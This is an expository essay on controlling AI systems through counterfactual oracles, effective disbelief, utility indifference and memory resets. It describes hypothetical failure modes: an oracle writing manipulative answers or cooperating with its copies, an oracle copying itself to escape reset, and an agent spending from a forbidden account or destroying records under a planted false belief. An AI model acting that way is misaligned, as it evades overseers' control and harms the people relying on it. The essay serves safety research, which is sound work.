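Effective disbelief can also control systems that do more than answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people wearing them. A human checks the age of one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, because the extra drink sales are worth far more than the occasional penalty. If its reward counts only for the guests a human checks, the robot acts as if every guest will be checked, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

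The proof requires that the agent cannot change the probability of Z. An oracle that could interfere with the random device would have a reason to do so. In the bank example, only a hidden answer can earn a point, so the oracle would try to cause erasures. If its score were the negative squared error, which is never above zero, it would try to prevent them.

Effective disbelief belongs to a family of *indifference methods*, which change what an AI cares about without requiring people to understand the rest of its goals. An early example, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), describes an AI guarded by a person with a detonator. Armstrong wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off, so it would have no reason to seize them. His method ties the explosion to a random event and adjusts the AI's utility so that both outcomes are worth the same on average. If the AI expects a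 utility of 10 when the explosives fail and 2 when they work, the designers add 8 to the utility of every future in which the explosives work. The AI still prefers some of those futures to others, whereas effective disbelief makes an AI ignore certain futures altogether.

Armstrong later proposed a more extreme version, the *false thermodynamic miracle*. An "on" signal travels down a wire, and there is a chance of perhaps one in 2^100 that random noise overwrites it. The AI gets its normal utility if the signal is overwritten and a constant utility if it is not, so it behaves as if the signal were certain to be overwritten. This works in theory for an AI that already maximises a utility function its designers wrote down. An oracle that has to learn from its erased answers needs a much more common event, because at one in 2^100 it would almost never receive a training example.

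### What an erasure must not reveal

The random device is needed because an oracle that expects no readers may infer a reason for their absence and base its forecast on it. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a financial panic sends everyone at the laboratory home, and that the bank fails on all of those days and on 5% of the others. If nothing else stops people reading the forecast, an oracle that is certain nobody will read it has to conclude that there is a panic, so it forecasts that the bank will fail.

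If a device also erases 1% of the answers, it causes most of the cases where an answer goes unread. But the chance of a panic given that nobody reads the answer is still about 9%, and the forecast is 14%. If the reward depends on whether the device erases the answer, rather than on whether anybody reads it, the chance of a panic stays at one in 1,000 and the forecast is about 5%.

Armstrong says the oracle's assumption about its message should change its expectations about later events but leave its view of earlier events almost untouched. If X is the assumption and B is any fact from before the message, the designers want P(B | X) ≈ P(B). He calls a random event that breaks this link between past and future a *scrambling point*. The same past can then lead to a future in which people read the answer or one in which they don't, so an erasure is no evidence about what came before. He suggests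 noisy wires, quantum events or chaotic processes. The event doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the oracle cannot work out the result.

An oracle more capable than its designers expected might be able to predict the device that triggers erasures. If the device takes its numbers from the computer's clock, an erasure implies that the clock shows a different time from the one the oracle sees, and the oracle might then doubt its other information too. Exact prediction would be worse, because the oracle would know which answers will be scored and have no reason to get the others right, including those people read. Armstrong had already noticed a related fault in his 2010 method. If the AI works out beforehand that one outcome is impossible, adjusting its utility can involve dividing zero by zero. He recommended a quantum measurement partly for that reason.

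### The dispute over planted beliefs

Readers of Armstrong's essay on impossible beliefs argued about whether effective disbelief avoids the faults of real disbelief. One commenter, V_V, wrote that the oracle could infer that its message gets out even after an erasure, for example because users can read its mind. It might also infer that the users were consulting an identical copy of it. V_V concluded that nobody can reliably control an agent by planting false beliefs in it.

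Armstrong answered that he was not planting false beliefs, because the oracle knows that people read its message in most possible worlds but doesn't care about those worlds. V_V was not persuaded, since the oracle still acts on a probability very different from the real one. It would also care about a world in which its message technically counted as unread but still influenced people.

A second commenter stated the objection more precisely. If believing that nobody will read its message would lead the oracle to infer a back channel and write a manipulative answer, then an oracle that acts exactly as if it believed this must write a manipulative answer too. Armstrong pointed out that changing an AI's beliefs differs from changing its rewards. If an AI starts with a prior of 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads, enough study of the coin will bring its estimate down to 1/2. If the designers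 double its reward for heads instead, it will keep acting as if the probability were 2/3, however much it learns. This difference disappears when the designers set a probability or a reward to zero, as they do here, so the second commenter was right that the two methods lead to the same actions, provided the oracle cannot affect the erasure.

Armstrong's better reply was that a back channel is very unlikely before anyone reads the message, and a truly random erasure is no evidence for one, so the oracle would give the possibility little weight. It would not start to act as if a back channel existed until it saw signs that somebody had read an answer it treats as erased. The second commenter accepted this.

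V_V still held that the oracle would consider a back channel likely. That doesn't follow if the device is random, but even an unlikely leak can matter. Let b be the chance that people learn an erased answer anyway. In the bank example, after an erasure, "will fail" is right with probability 0.05 + 0.93b, and "will survive" with probability 0.95. The oracle would switch to the harmful answer only if b were above about 97%. The threshold is this high because "will fail" has only a 5% chance of being right if nobody reads it.

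An oracle that writes free text might not face that loss. It could give the accurate forecast and add a few persuasive sentences that help the forecast come true if anybody reads them. If the grader ignores the extra sentences, they don't change the oracle's score after a successful erasure and they raise it after a leak, so the oracle does better by adding them whenever b is above zero. V_V's objection is therefore weak when applied to an oracle with two possible answers and much stronger when applied to one that writes reports. Limiting the answer to a number or a choice from a list would remove most of the opportunity to persuade.

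### Language models and self-knowledge

Rubi and Johannes draw a similar distinction for systems that learn from data. The counterfactual can be in the oracle's objective. The oracle then understands the real world, including its own existence, and uses that knowledge to forecast what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Or the counterfactual can be in the oracle's model of the world, so that the oracle doesn't know people will see its forecasts.

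An oracle with a counterfactual objective is much easier to build than one that doesn't know it can affect the world, since training on erased answers should encourage that objective. To build the second kind, developers would have to find and remove everything the model knows about itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that it could never work this out. Even the statement that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue. Removing so much could also make the forecasts worse. Rubi and Johannes would still prefer the second kind if somebody could build it, because its ignorance makes it easier to keep from doing harm. An oracle with a counterfactual objective knows it can affect the world, and its safety depends on training having given it exactly that objective.

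### Why the episode ends before anyone reads

The two versions would be in different states if they were still running when somebody read the answer. The oracle with a prior of zero could not accept that its answer had been read, so it would have to explain the evidence some other way, perhaps by deciding that the operators were only pretending to have read it. If it kept running, this false belief would affect how it interpreted everything that followed.

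The oracle with effective disbelief would not be surprised. Once it was certain that there had been no erasure, its reward would be zero whatever it did, so it would be indifferent to everything that followed and have no reason to answer another question or avoid causing damage. If it instead saw a one-in-a-billion chance that the device had erased its answer and that all the signs of reading were misleading, it would plan as if that were true, because its actions could affect its reward only in that case. Armstrong agreed that it would do this even while knowing that the assumption was almost certainly false.

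He answered that, in the design he published with O'Rourke, operators shut the oracle down before anyone reads its answer, so it never receives the evidence that would confuse it or make it indifferent. The next question goes to a fresh oracle, but the operators can keep any weight changes from episodes in which the answer was erased, because the oracle's assumption that nobody would read its answer was true in those episodes.

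### Repeated questions and other oracles

An erasure leaves the operators without an answer they probably needed. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against the obvious response, which is to ask a second oracle. If the first oracle expects this, it earns a reward only in a world where people read the second oracle's answer. It then forecasts E(F | E₁), where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer. The operators wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), where E₂ is the erasure of the second oracle's answer, so that both are hidden. To get that forecast, they have to leave an erased question alone until the outcome is known. Rubi and Johannes expect that people would find this hard, and might ask the same question again in different words without noticing.

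Two organisations can cause the same problem even if both follow the rule. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, and depositors panic if either oracle outputs "will fail". When the first company's device erases an answer, people can still read the other company's. If the second oracle outputs "will fail", the bank fails with probability 0.98, so the first oracle's most accurate answer is also "will fail". The same is true for the second oracle, so each forecast supports the other. It would be just as stable for both to output "will survive". The design therefore no longer rules out a panic, even though neither oracle is optimising for one.

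The companies could agree to reward their oracles only when both answers are erased. If two independent devices each erased 1% of answers, both answers would be erased for one in 10,000 questions. A shared device could erase both for one in 100. Either way, the companies would have to cooperate closely, and an oracle that neither knew about could still make the arrangement fail.

A reader of *An Oracle standard trick* objected that an oracle in repeated use might conclude that people are reading an identical oracle's message, and start cooperating with that oracle. Suppose two copies of the bank oracle receive the same question and always give the same answer, and the device erases only one of them. An oracle that considers only what its own output causes takes the other copy's answer as given. An oracle that reasons "whatever I say, my copy will say too" concludes that "will fail" would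 be right with probability 0.98 and "will survive" with probability 0.95, so it chooses "will fail", as the ordinary oracle did. Erasure alone doesn't prevent this cooperation. The reply in that discussion was that the oracle has no inaccurate beliefs and that designers could add a separate barrier against cooperation.

Another option is to change the imagined world. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that forecasts a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build another oracle and ask it the same question. Imagining a world where nobody could build any oracle avoids this problem. However, that world is so unlike the real one that some forecasts about it would be useless, and no random device can produce examples of it for training. They also suggest imagining a world in which a much simpler oracle with fixed answers replaces the original. People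 there would still get a forecast, so they would have less reason to look for another, and the simple oracle could not react to anyone else's predictions.

### Erasing answers only in the plan

Holtman's oracle erases answers only in a model, so real users see every answer. It uses two models. The first, which he calls the learning world, describes what really happens, and the oracle keeps improving it from observations. The second, the planning world, is a copy of the first, except that people there see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. The oracle works out which answer would be the best forecast in the planning world and then displays it on a real screen. When asked about the bank, it considers a world where depositors read nothing, finds a 5% chance of failure and says "will survive".

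The false assumption that nobody will read the answer is part of the planning world, which the oracle uses only to choose an answer. When people do read it, the oracle adds that observation to the learning world, where nothing contradicts it. The oracle then plans its next answer from the actual situation, so it doesn't need a reset to clear up an impossible belief, although operators may want one for other reasons.

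Learning is difficult for this oracle because it has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, but it always displays an answer, so its records contain no blank screens. Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures supply this evidence, and Holtman describes them as a special kind of exploration. He suggests instead using times when people asked about something else. A forecast of wheat prices gives depositors no more information about their bank than a blank screen does, so their behaviour on those days shows what they do without a forecast about the bank. But people may ask about wheat when the banks are calm and about the bank when they are already worried. An oracle that learned from the wheat days would then underestimate the danger, and without real erasures the operators would have no direct way to discover the error.

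Holtman's oracle also has the second-oracle problem. If people in the planning world see a blank screen and consult another system instead, the forecast again includes an oracle's influence.

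## What an agent does with a false belief it can never give up

An agent that keeps working has to explain things it considers impossible, whereas operators can reset an oracle before it needs to. Armstrong imagines an agent that assigns zero probability to John F. Kennedy's assassination and describes how its behaviour would change over time.

If the agent were in charge of Kennedy's security on the day he was shot, it would send the bodyguards home because it would believe nobody was going to kill him. After the shooting, it would reject all the evidence. It would conclude that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a twin or an actor. To explain so much false evidence, it would come to believe in a vast conspiracy to fake the assassination. It would even count the well-known conspiracy theories about Kennedy's death as part of that conspiracy, because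 in all of them somebody killed him.

The agent then investigates, and every lead comes to nothing. It stops expecting anyone to confess and starts expecting the next document or witness to indicate that the president was assassinated, since such thorough conspirators will probably stay thorough. If it investigates for long enough, it may find a miracle easier to believe in than a conspiracy that never leaves a trace. It might decide that the gunman, Lee Harvey Oswald, missed, and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. For a while the agent is open to other miracles too, but it finds none, so it settles on a single miracle that cannot happen again and left no physical trace. It then makes almost the same forecasts as someone who accepts the ordinary story.

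### How long each explanation lasts

Armstrong gives no figures, but an invented example shows how one explanation could replace another. Suppose the agent is at first almost sure that any report of a shooting is a mistake, and gives a conspiracy a prior probability of 10^−6 and a miracle 10^−20. Each further confirming clue would appear with probability 0.01 if the report were a mistake, 0.9 if there were a conspiracy (since conspirators sometimes slip up), and 1 if there were a miracle.

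For every clue that arrives, the agent multiplies the probability of each explanation by how strongly that explanation predicted the clue, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After n clues, the odds of a miracle against a conspiracy are

10^−14 × (1/0.9)^n,

which first exceed 1 when n is 306.

| Confirming clues so far | Leading explanation | Its probability | Chance the agent gives the next clue of confirming the assassination |
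|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mistake | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 3 | Mistake | 58% | 39% |
| 4 | Conspiracy | 98% | 89% |
| 100 | Conspiracy | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 262 | Conspiracy | 99% | 90% |
| 306 | Miracle | Just over 50% | 95% |
| 350 | Miracle | 99% | 99.9% |

The clues have to be independent, so fifty newspapers that reprint the same photograph count as one clue. An agent with ordinary beliefs would expect nearly every clue to confirm the assassination. After five clues, the denier's forecasts differ from that agent's by only about ten percentage points, but for the next 300 clues it believes that powerful people are forging everything it sees. Checking how well it predicts new evidence would therefore reveal little about how strange its other beliefs are.

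The figure of 306 also depends on the conspirators' success rate staying at 90%, but the agent in Armstrong's story raises its estimate of that rate as they keep succeeding. Suppose it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A run of n confirming clues then has a probability of 1/(n + 1) under the conspiracy explanation, so it would take about 10^14 clues for a miracle to become as likely as a conspiracy, far more than any real investigation would find. After 306 clues, this agent would still believe in the conspiracy and would expect the next clue to confirm the assassination with a probability of 99.7%. To reach Armstrong's last stage in a reasonable time, the agent has to consider a flawless conspiracy extremely unlikely from the start, even compared with a miracle.

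### Zero and almost zero

Bayes' rule can raise a tiny probability but never a zero one. Suppose the odds against a claim are a billion to one, and each clue is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Nine clues bring the claim to even odds, because 10^−9 × 10^9 = 1. A tenth raises its probability to about 91%.

Nine clues are enough only if no other explanation predicts them nearly as well. If the assassination in the Kennedy example has a prior of 10^−9 and predicts every clue with certainty, it takes 66 clues before it becomes more probable than the conspiracy, which starts a thousand times more probable and predicts each clue with probability 0.9. The agent still believes in a conspiracy for a while, but for less time, and it ends up believing the truth.

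A small enough prior can have the same effect as a prior of zero. If the agent gave the assassination a prior of 10^−25, it would come to believe in the miracle, which started out 100,000 times more probable. The two explanations predict the same evidence, so more evidence would never change that ratio. To ensure that an agent can recover from a false belief, designers would have to avoid priors of zero and also keep the true explanation from starting out much less probable than any strange one that fits the same facts.

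An agent can also come to assign a claim zero probability without anyone intending it. In the discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that an agent's prior is often the result of its earlier reasoning. If a program rounds a very small probability down to zero during that reasoning, later evidence cannot raise it again. Another possible remedy from the discussion is to let the agent go back through its reasoning and undo the step that ruled the claim out, as people do. This would require a different design from Armstrong's purely Bayesian agent. That agent need not even have a model of itself that would let it doubt its own sanity, although it might act as if it did.

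### When the belief stops controlling the agent

Armstrong takes this as a warning to anyone who hopes to control an AI permanently by giving it a false belief. The belief controls the agent only through the expectations it creates, and those can return to normal while the agent still holds the belief.

Suppose a company wants to keep its purchasing agent from spending from a reserve account, so it makes the agent certain that the bank closed the account last year. At first the agent doesn't try to use the account. Then it sees statements arrive and colleagues pay bills from the account. It may suspect fraud at first, but it eventually concludes that, because of some bank error it can't explain, payments from the closed account go through. The agent can now spend the money even though it is still certain that the bank closed the account.

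The period before that conclusion is more dangerous, and Armstrong expects the largest errors after a moderate amount of investigation. Most people's daily lives would hardly change if they disbelieved in the assassination. Someone who investigated it a little would start to believe in extraordinarily efficient government conspiracies, and someone who investigated further would believe in miracles generally. Only a massive investigation would narrow this to a belief in one particular miracle. The problem is worst when an agent's decisions depend on the disputed fact and it has little other relevant evidence. The purchasing agent might freeze the company's other accounts or report its colleagues to the police long before it worked out that the payments were real.

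Effective disbelief, where the agent knows the truth but its reward ignores the cases in which it is true, can stop affecting the agent's behavior sooner than an actual false belief. In the false thermodynamic miracle, the AI's reward counts only futures in which random noise overwrites an "on" signal. If the AI later sees that the signal arrived as "on", it acts as if noise overwrote the signal with an identical one, since that is the only remaining possibility its reward counts. An oracle that sees people reading its answer does the same. From then on, the AI behaves like one with its normal goals that knows the signal is on. It skips the stage of suspecting a conspiracy because noise on the wire already provides a miracle that fits what it sees.

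A reader of Armstrong's essay noticed another problem for this kind of agent. Suppose its reward is constant in every world where somebody assassinated Kennedy, so it cares only about worlds where nobody did. As evidence of the assassination accumulates, those worlds become extremely improbable. Their probability gets closer to that of worlds where the agent can change the past, which are also extremely improbable. The agent might then put great effort into looking for a way to prevent the assassination after the fact. An agent with a true zero prior on the assassination would have no reason to try, since it is already certain that nobody killed Kennedy.

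### Scrambling points

The miracle in the Kennedy story is a scrambling point, like the random event that hides an oracle's answer. Without it, a world where somebody killed Kennedy and a world where nobody did should look different today. The miracle lets both lead to the same present, in which everything looks as if somebody killed him. Let K stand for the assassination, N for its absence, D for everything the agent has seen and A for some later event. The agent's forecasts are normal again when

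P(A | N, D) ≈ P(A | K, D).

Its false belief then affects only its view of the past.

The designers of an oracle, by contrast, want it to change its expectations about what happens next without changing its view of what has already happened. Armstrong's oracle can do this because an erasure lets the same past lead to either future.

More dramatic assumptions also must not change what the oracle believes about the past. *An Oracle standard trick* suggests that when an oracle's score depends on one isolated reader's reaction, designers could make it act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that reader can talk to anyone. A commenter worried that this would affect its answers to other questions. An oracle that really expected the explosion might infer that a war had already begun, and so give wrong answers about this morning's diplomacy. Designers can avoid this by having the oracle act as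 if a random process will set off the bomb, since that gives it no reason to infer a war.

The Kennedy case also works more easily than the oracle case. The Kennedy denier has to find only one route from its false past to the present it sees, and Armstrong expects it to find one eventually if the world is complex and random enough. If there were no such route, the evidence would have a probability of zero under everything the agent considered possible, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The oracle's designers have to ensure that the random event leads to the same probabilities for the future in every past the oracle considers realistic. Otherwise, the oracle can treat the event as evidence of which past is real.

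The oracle still faces the denier's problem if it is running when somebody reads its message. Armstrong writes that with oracles "we can simply reset them", while other agents "might have to behave more like the JFK assassination disbeliever." Even for oracles, this assumes that the operators control the reset. *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online critique, objects that operators have to give an oracle some time to think and train, during which a sufficiently intelligent one might copy or otherwise preserve itself.

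Resetting the Kennedy denier wouldn't remove its false belief, because that belief is in its prior. The reset would erase the investigation that had made its forecasts normal and return it to the stage where it sends the bodyguards home. With the figures above, an agent reset after every 100 clues would never reach the miracle. It would spend nearly all its time believing in a conspiracy, with a short period of recklessness after each reset.

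### Changing the stakes instead of the odds

Designers could try to avoid these stages by leaving the agent's beliefs alone and changing its rewards. *Utility vs Probability* generalises effective disbelief to beliefs that are not at zero or one. Suppose the designers want an AI to act as if the odds of an event X were twice what it believes. They can double the difference that its choices make to its utility when X happens and leave everything else unchanged. Let g be how much more utility one action gives than another if X happens, and h the same difference if X does not happen. Both methods make the AI choose the first action when

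2 × P(X) × g + (1 − P(X)) × h

is above zero, where P(X) is the probability the AI originally gave to X.

A street seller can stock umbrellas, which earn 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, or newspapers, which earn 3 in any weather. With a 25% chance of rain, umbrellas earn 2.5 on average, so the seller stocks newspapers. Doubling the odds of rain from 1:3 to 2:3 raises the chance to 40%. Umbrellas then earn 4 on average, and the seller switches to them. If the seller instead keeps the 25% forecast but earnings on rainy days count double, umbrellas are worth 5 on average and newspapers 3.75, so the seller makes the same switch.

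As with effective disbelief, the equivalence fails if the AI can affect X. A seller who could make it rain would now have a reason to, since even newspapers count for 6 on a wet day and 3 on a dry one. The designers can balance rain and dry weather by adding a constant to the value of one of them, as Armstrong did with the detonator, but they need the AI's own probability estimates to calculate it. The balance can still fail later. If X is the result of a coin toss, the AI may be indifferent to it until somebody it dislikes bets on heads. This balance is harder to maintain for an autonomous agent than for an oracle that gives one answer, because the agent meets many such events and has more ways to interfere.

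According to a mathematical comment on *Utility vs Probability*, a change in utilities can make up for a change in beliefs only if the new beliefs do not give zero probability to anything the old ones considered possible. If an agent wrongly gives an event a probability of one in a billion, its designers could in principle make the event matter to it by multiplying the stakes by about a billion, but no multiplier would work if the probability were zero. Changing the odds also cannot reproduce every change in utility. If designers changed the seller's rewards so that newspapers became the better choice in rain, it would stock newspapers when it saw rain. With the original rewards, it would stock umbrellas when it saw rain, whatever odds the designers had given it beforehand, unless they had set the chance of rain to zero.

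Another commenter questioned whether changing utilities is safer than planting beliefs, since both lead to the same actions. The person who replied admitted preferring utility changes largely because other proposals for giving AIs false beliefs had failed. They then suggested that a designer who changes one probability also has to adjust every related probability, while changes in utility stay consistent automatically. The commenter refuted this argument by pointing out that multiplying the probability of every possible world in which X happens by the same factor also keeps the beliefs consistent, and has the same effect as showing the AI evidence for X.

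According to *An Oracle standard trick*, an AI that improves its own program is more likely to keep its values than to keep an odd rule about how it makes decisions. This would help a method based on the agent's values last, but it would also preserve any strange behaviour that follows when the agent sees that the event it cares about almost certainly didn't happen.

### If the agent acts before the investigation ends

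Armstrong's denier becomes almost normal because it keeps investigating and finds nothing that supports the conspiracy. An agent with other work might stop much sooner. After 50 clues in the example, it is almost certain there is a conspiracy, and another clue of the same kind would barely change its plans. If looking for more clues takes time or money, the agent has little reason to continue, and it will keep acting as if the conspiracy were real.

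The agent might also do something irreversible while the conspiracy is its leading explanation, which lasts from the 4th clue to the 305th. If it has a 1% chance of taking a drastic step after each of those clues, such as destroying records it believes somebody forged, the chance that it takes at least one is about 95%. Even at 0.1% per clue, the chance is 26%. These figures are invented too, but a small risk per clue does add up over hundreds of clues. Returning to normal forecasts later wouldn't bring the records back, and destroying them would also remove clues that could have moved the agent past the conspiracy.

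An agent's actions can also produce evidence that seems to support what it believes. An agent that accuses officials of faking a death may find that they have stopped answering its questions and are meeting in private to discuss how to respond. Suppose it considers discovering such a meeting ten times as likely under a conspiracy as under a miracle. It then needs 22 additional ordinary clues to offset each meeting it discovers. If it discovers one meeting for every 21 ordinary clues, it will never consider the miracle more likely than the conspiracy.

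An ideal Bayesian reasoner would usually avoid this trap. It would realise that officials, guilty or not, tend to hold private meetings about anyone who accuses them of fraud, so the meetings would hardly affect its beliefs. This reasoning requires an accurate model of its own effect on other people. An agent that treats people's reactions to its accusations as independent evidence could remain at the conspiracy stage for as long as it keeps making them.

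Some of the evidence for a conspiracy might be real, because people who control an agent through a false belief have a secret to keep from it. The company in the bank example might start hiding the account's statements to keep the agent from learning that payments go through. If the agent found the hidden statements, it would be right to conclude that people were deceiving it. Even if it found the record of its designers setting the probability to zero, it could not conclude that the belief was false.

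## Why an autonomous agent cannot simply be reset

If an operator finds that an agent has formed a false belief while working, they can try wiping the agent and starting again. This may not be enough, as an invented example shows.

A company that makes pumps uses an AI agent to buy parts. On Monday the agent reads an insolvency notice for a firm called Northgate Castings and concludes that the company's supplier of that name is bankrupt, but the notice is about a different firm. The agent cancels three orders, buys more expensive castings elsewhere and emails colleagues in production and accounts. On Tuesday somebody who has just spoken to the supplier notices the mistake, and the operators reset the agent. It starts again by reading the company's mail, finds its own messages and a reply from accounts confirming that they have stopped paying Northgate, and again concludes that the supplier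 is bankrupt.

The argument that operators cannot simply reset an autonomous agent has five premises:

1. The state that holds the false belief also holds what the task needs.
2. The agent's past actions stay in the world.
3. The same evidence and the same weights can produce the same belief again.
4. A long task has no natural end at which to reset.
5. An agent with goals beyond the episode has a reason to avoid the reset or prepare for it.

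The argument holds even if not all five apply to every task. Even a successful reset is a setback if it discards useful state, and a single email that brings the belief back can make a reset fail.

### What the agent loses along with the belief

By Tuesday the agent's context also contains prices from six suppliers, a list of delivery dates and an engineer's warning that one of the cheaper castings cracks in cold weather. Clearing the context removes all of this. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), which proposes a design for agents, treats this loss as a basic limitation of language models.

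In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) expects agents to need records of past events for planning as well as recall. He points to research on people with damaged memory, who also struggle to imagine future situations or solve open-ended problems. He doubts developers can avoid the issue by giving an agent its whole history as text. The model would have to process that history again at every step, and the history of an agent that worked for decades would probably exceed any context window.

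An operator could instead delete only the statement that Northgate is bankrupt. But *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that information can survive in the model's later messages, which may refer to it indirectly. Stored notes have the same problem. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes memory software that shows a model its old notes while it writes new ones, so facts pass from one note to the next. In one test, a model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. The purchasing agent might first note that Northgate is bankrupt, then that it should buy castings elsewhere until further notice, and then that the castings budget must rise by 12%. Deleting the first note would leave the other two in place, even though both are based on the bankruptcy.

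How much a full reset loses depends on what the company has recorded elsewhere. The prices and delivery dates are probably in its ordering system, so a new session can look them up, but the engineer's warning may exist only in the conversation. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes discarding much of an agent's state after every session, including its reasoning, its record of tool use and its failed attempts. The system keeps a change only if the user accepts it. Such an agent would lose little in a reset, because the useful part of its work is already in storage. However, if a manager had approved the mistaken cancellations on Monday, the system would have stored that mistake too.

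### Who puts the world back

Resetting the agent doesn't withdraw the three cancellations Northgate received. A rollback can restore backed-up files, but a person still has to reinstate the orders, cancel the replacements and correct the emails.

Robotics researchers have measured what happens when nobody does this kind of work. By a reset they usually mean returning the robot and the objects around it to their starting positions, while the robot keeps what it has learned. Resetting an oracle instead clears the AI and leaves the world as it is. The robot experiments show how much a learning system can depend on somebody restoring its surroundings, but they don't measure the effects of wiping an agent's memory.

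Restoring the scene takes no effort in a simulator, but in a laboratory a person often has to do it after every attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to make simulated robots reset the scene themselves. They trained one *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, to perform the task and a second to return everything to the start. Before each action, the second policy estimated how well it could return to the start afterwards. If the estimate was too low, it took over before the robot could act.

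In one experiment, a robot had to push a puck that it could knock out of reach. It eventually did as well as a robot with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and ended up performing better. Learning only the task, without any resets, failed even where the robot could undo everything it did. For example, a robot learning to catch a ball in a cup earned the maximum reward by keeping the ball there after the first catch, so it stopped practising the catch.

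Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, introduced EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks. They reset the scene only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, about a thousand times less often than in ordinary training. Methods built for rare resets did well on some tasks, with the best scoring 0.98 out of 1 for moving a mug and 1 for closing a door. The best score for inserting a peg was 0.02, while training with frequent resets reached 1. The peg tended to get stuck around the box it was supposed to go into.

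Later work solved that particular problem. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reported a method that matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and the peg. But EARL still restores the scene occasionally, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of the field, notes that EARL's results therefore don't show how robots would learn if the scene were never restored.

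Training still depends on resets, even with large pretrained models. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The simulated robots had to put objects on receptacles. Several tasks shared one table, and each task lasted up to 80 steps. The researchers varied how often they restored the table during training, then tested the models on freshly arranged tables.

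| Table restored during training | Success rate of OpenVLA | Success rate of SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

As the robots worked, the objects spread out and eventually moved out of reach, so the robots could earn no more reward from them. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points with one every 32. With resets every 32 tasks, also restoring the table whenever an object was out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. Training the robot to move objects back by itself did no better than the resets every 32 tasks. Restoring unrecoverable scenes still worked best when Wu and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 1,000 resets, so well-timed resets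 helped more than those on a fixed schedule.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested whether the difficulty comes from irreversible changes or from the tasks being hard. A simulated arm moved objects to targets closer and closer to the edge of a table. Without resets, the share of trials that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With resets, it stayed at zero. With a shelf added below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but the arm never got permanently stuck.

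The reason is simple arithmetic. If each step carries a probability ε of an irreversible mistake, the chance of having avoided one after t steps is

(1 − ε)^t.

If ε is 0.1%, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63% after 1,000 steps. Resetting every 100 steps keeps that chance below 10% per episode and restores the scene before the next one. An agent can also lower ε by learning what to avoid. In a navigation task with a trap that pulled robots in, one method that planned ahead got trapped while exploring, but learned to cross fast enough to escape it.

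With real robots, a person or a machine has to do the resetting. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a cheap robot arm with two policies that undo each other's work. One puts a cube in a tray, and the other takes it out. A person steps in when the cube is out of reach. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm lifts a humanoid robot back up when it starts to fall. *ReBound* (2026) describes a small real car that learned to drive continuous laps because a second policy recovered it after collisions, although the researchers trained it this way only once.

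Some of the purchasing agent's actions are also easier to undo than others. The agent can order the castings again, much as the arm takes the cube back out of the tray. But if Northgate has already given the production time to another customer, the agent's company may not get it back. A correction also won't make colleagues forget the first email.

A mismatch between a fresh agent and a changed world can itself cause errors. The cube-placing policy in Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment worked when they ran it alone but failed all five times in the continuous loop. Each episode in the loop began with the arm wherever the last one had left it, while all the training examples began from one fixed position. Returning the arm to that position solved the problem. The purchasing agent faces a similar mismatch after its reset, when its memory is back to Monday morning but the orders are as it left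 them on Monday night.

Training with rare resets can prepare an agent for unfamiliar starting positions. Sharma and colleagues tested policies from such positions on the mug task. A policy trained with frequent resets lost 37% of its performance, while two trained with rare resets lost 2% and 14%.

### How the belief comes back

On Tuesday the insolvency notice is still online, and the agent has the same weights as when it misread the notice on Monday. The mailbox also contains a record of what the agent concluded. The operators had removed the false belief from the context, but it returned when the agent read the mailbox.

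The agent may even become more confident than before. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that Northgate is bankrupt and considers the notice 900 times as likely if Northgate is bankrupt as if it isn't. On Monday the notice raises its estimate to 90%. On Tuesday it reads the notice again, together with the emails and the reply from accounts. If it treats this correspondence as independent evidence that is ten times as likely if Northgate is bankrupt, its estimate rises to 99%, even though nobody has learned anything new about Northgate. The extra confidence comes entirely from the agent's own actions.

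If the agent recognised that its own mistake had started the correspondence, it would give the correspondence no weight and its estimate would return to 90%. Removing the notice would help more, since the correspondence alone would bring the estimate to only about 9%. But false evidence can accumulate. If the production team has also warned customers about delays, and the agent counts that warning as another independent sign of the same strength, its estimate reaches 50% even without the notice.

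A reset can also erase a correction. If a colleague had told the agent on Tuesday morning that Northgate was still trading, the agent could have used this for the rest of the session. A reset would have erased the correction but left the emails that contradict it in the mailbox. The operators would have done better to send a follow-up email that the new session could read.

The mistake won't necessarily recur. As Perrier and Bennett point out in *Position* (2025), a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and small changes in wording can change its answer a lot. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session with their robot arm, one policy failed twice in a row by hovering a centimetre or two above the cube. In later sessions failures did not cluster, and the arm placed the cube in 8 of the 13 attempts that came straight after a failed one. Trying again from the same state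 can work when chance played a part in the failure.

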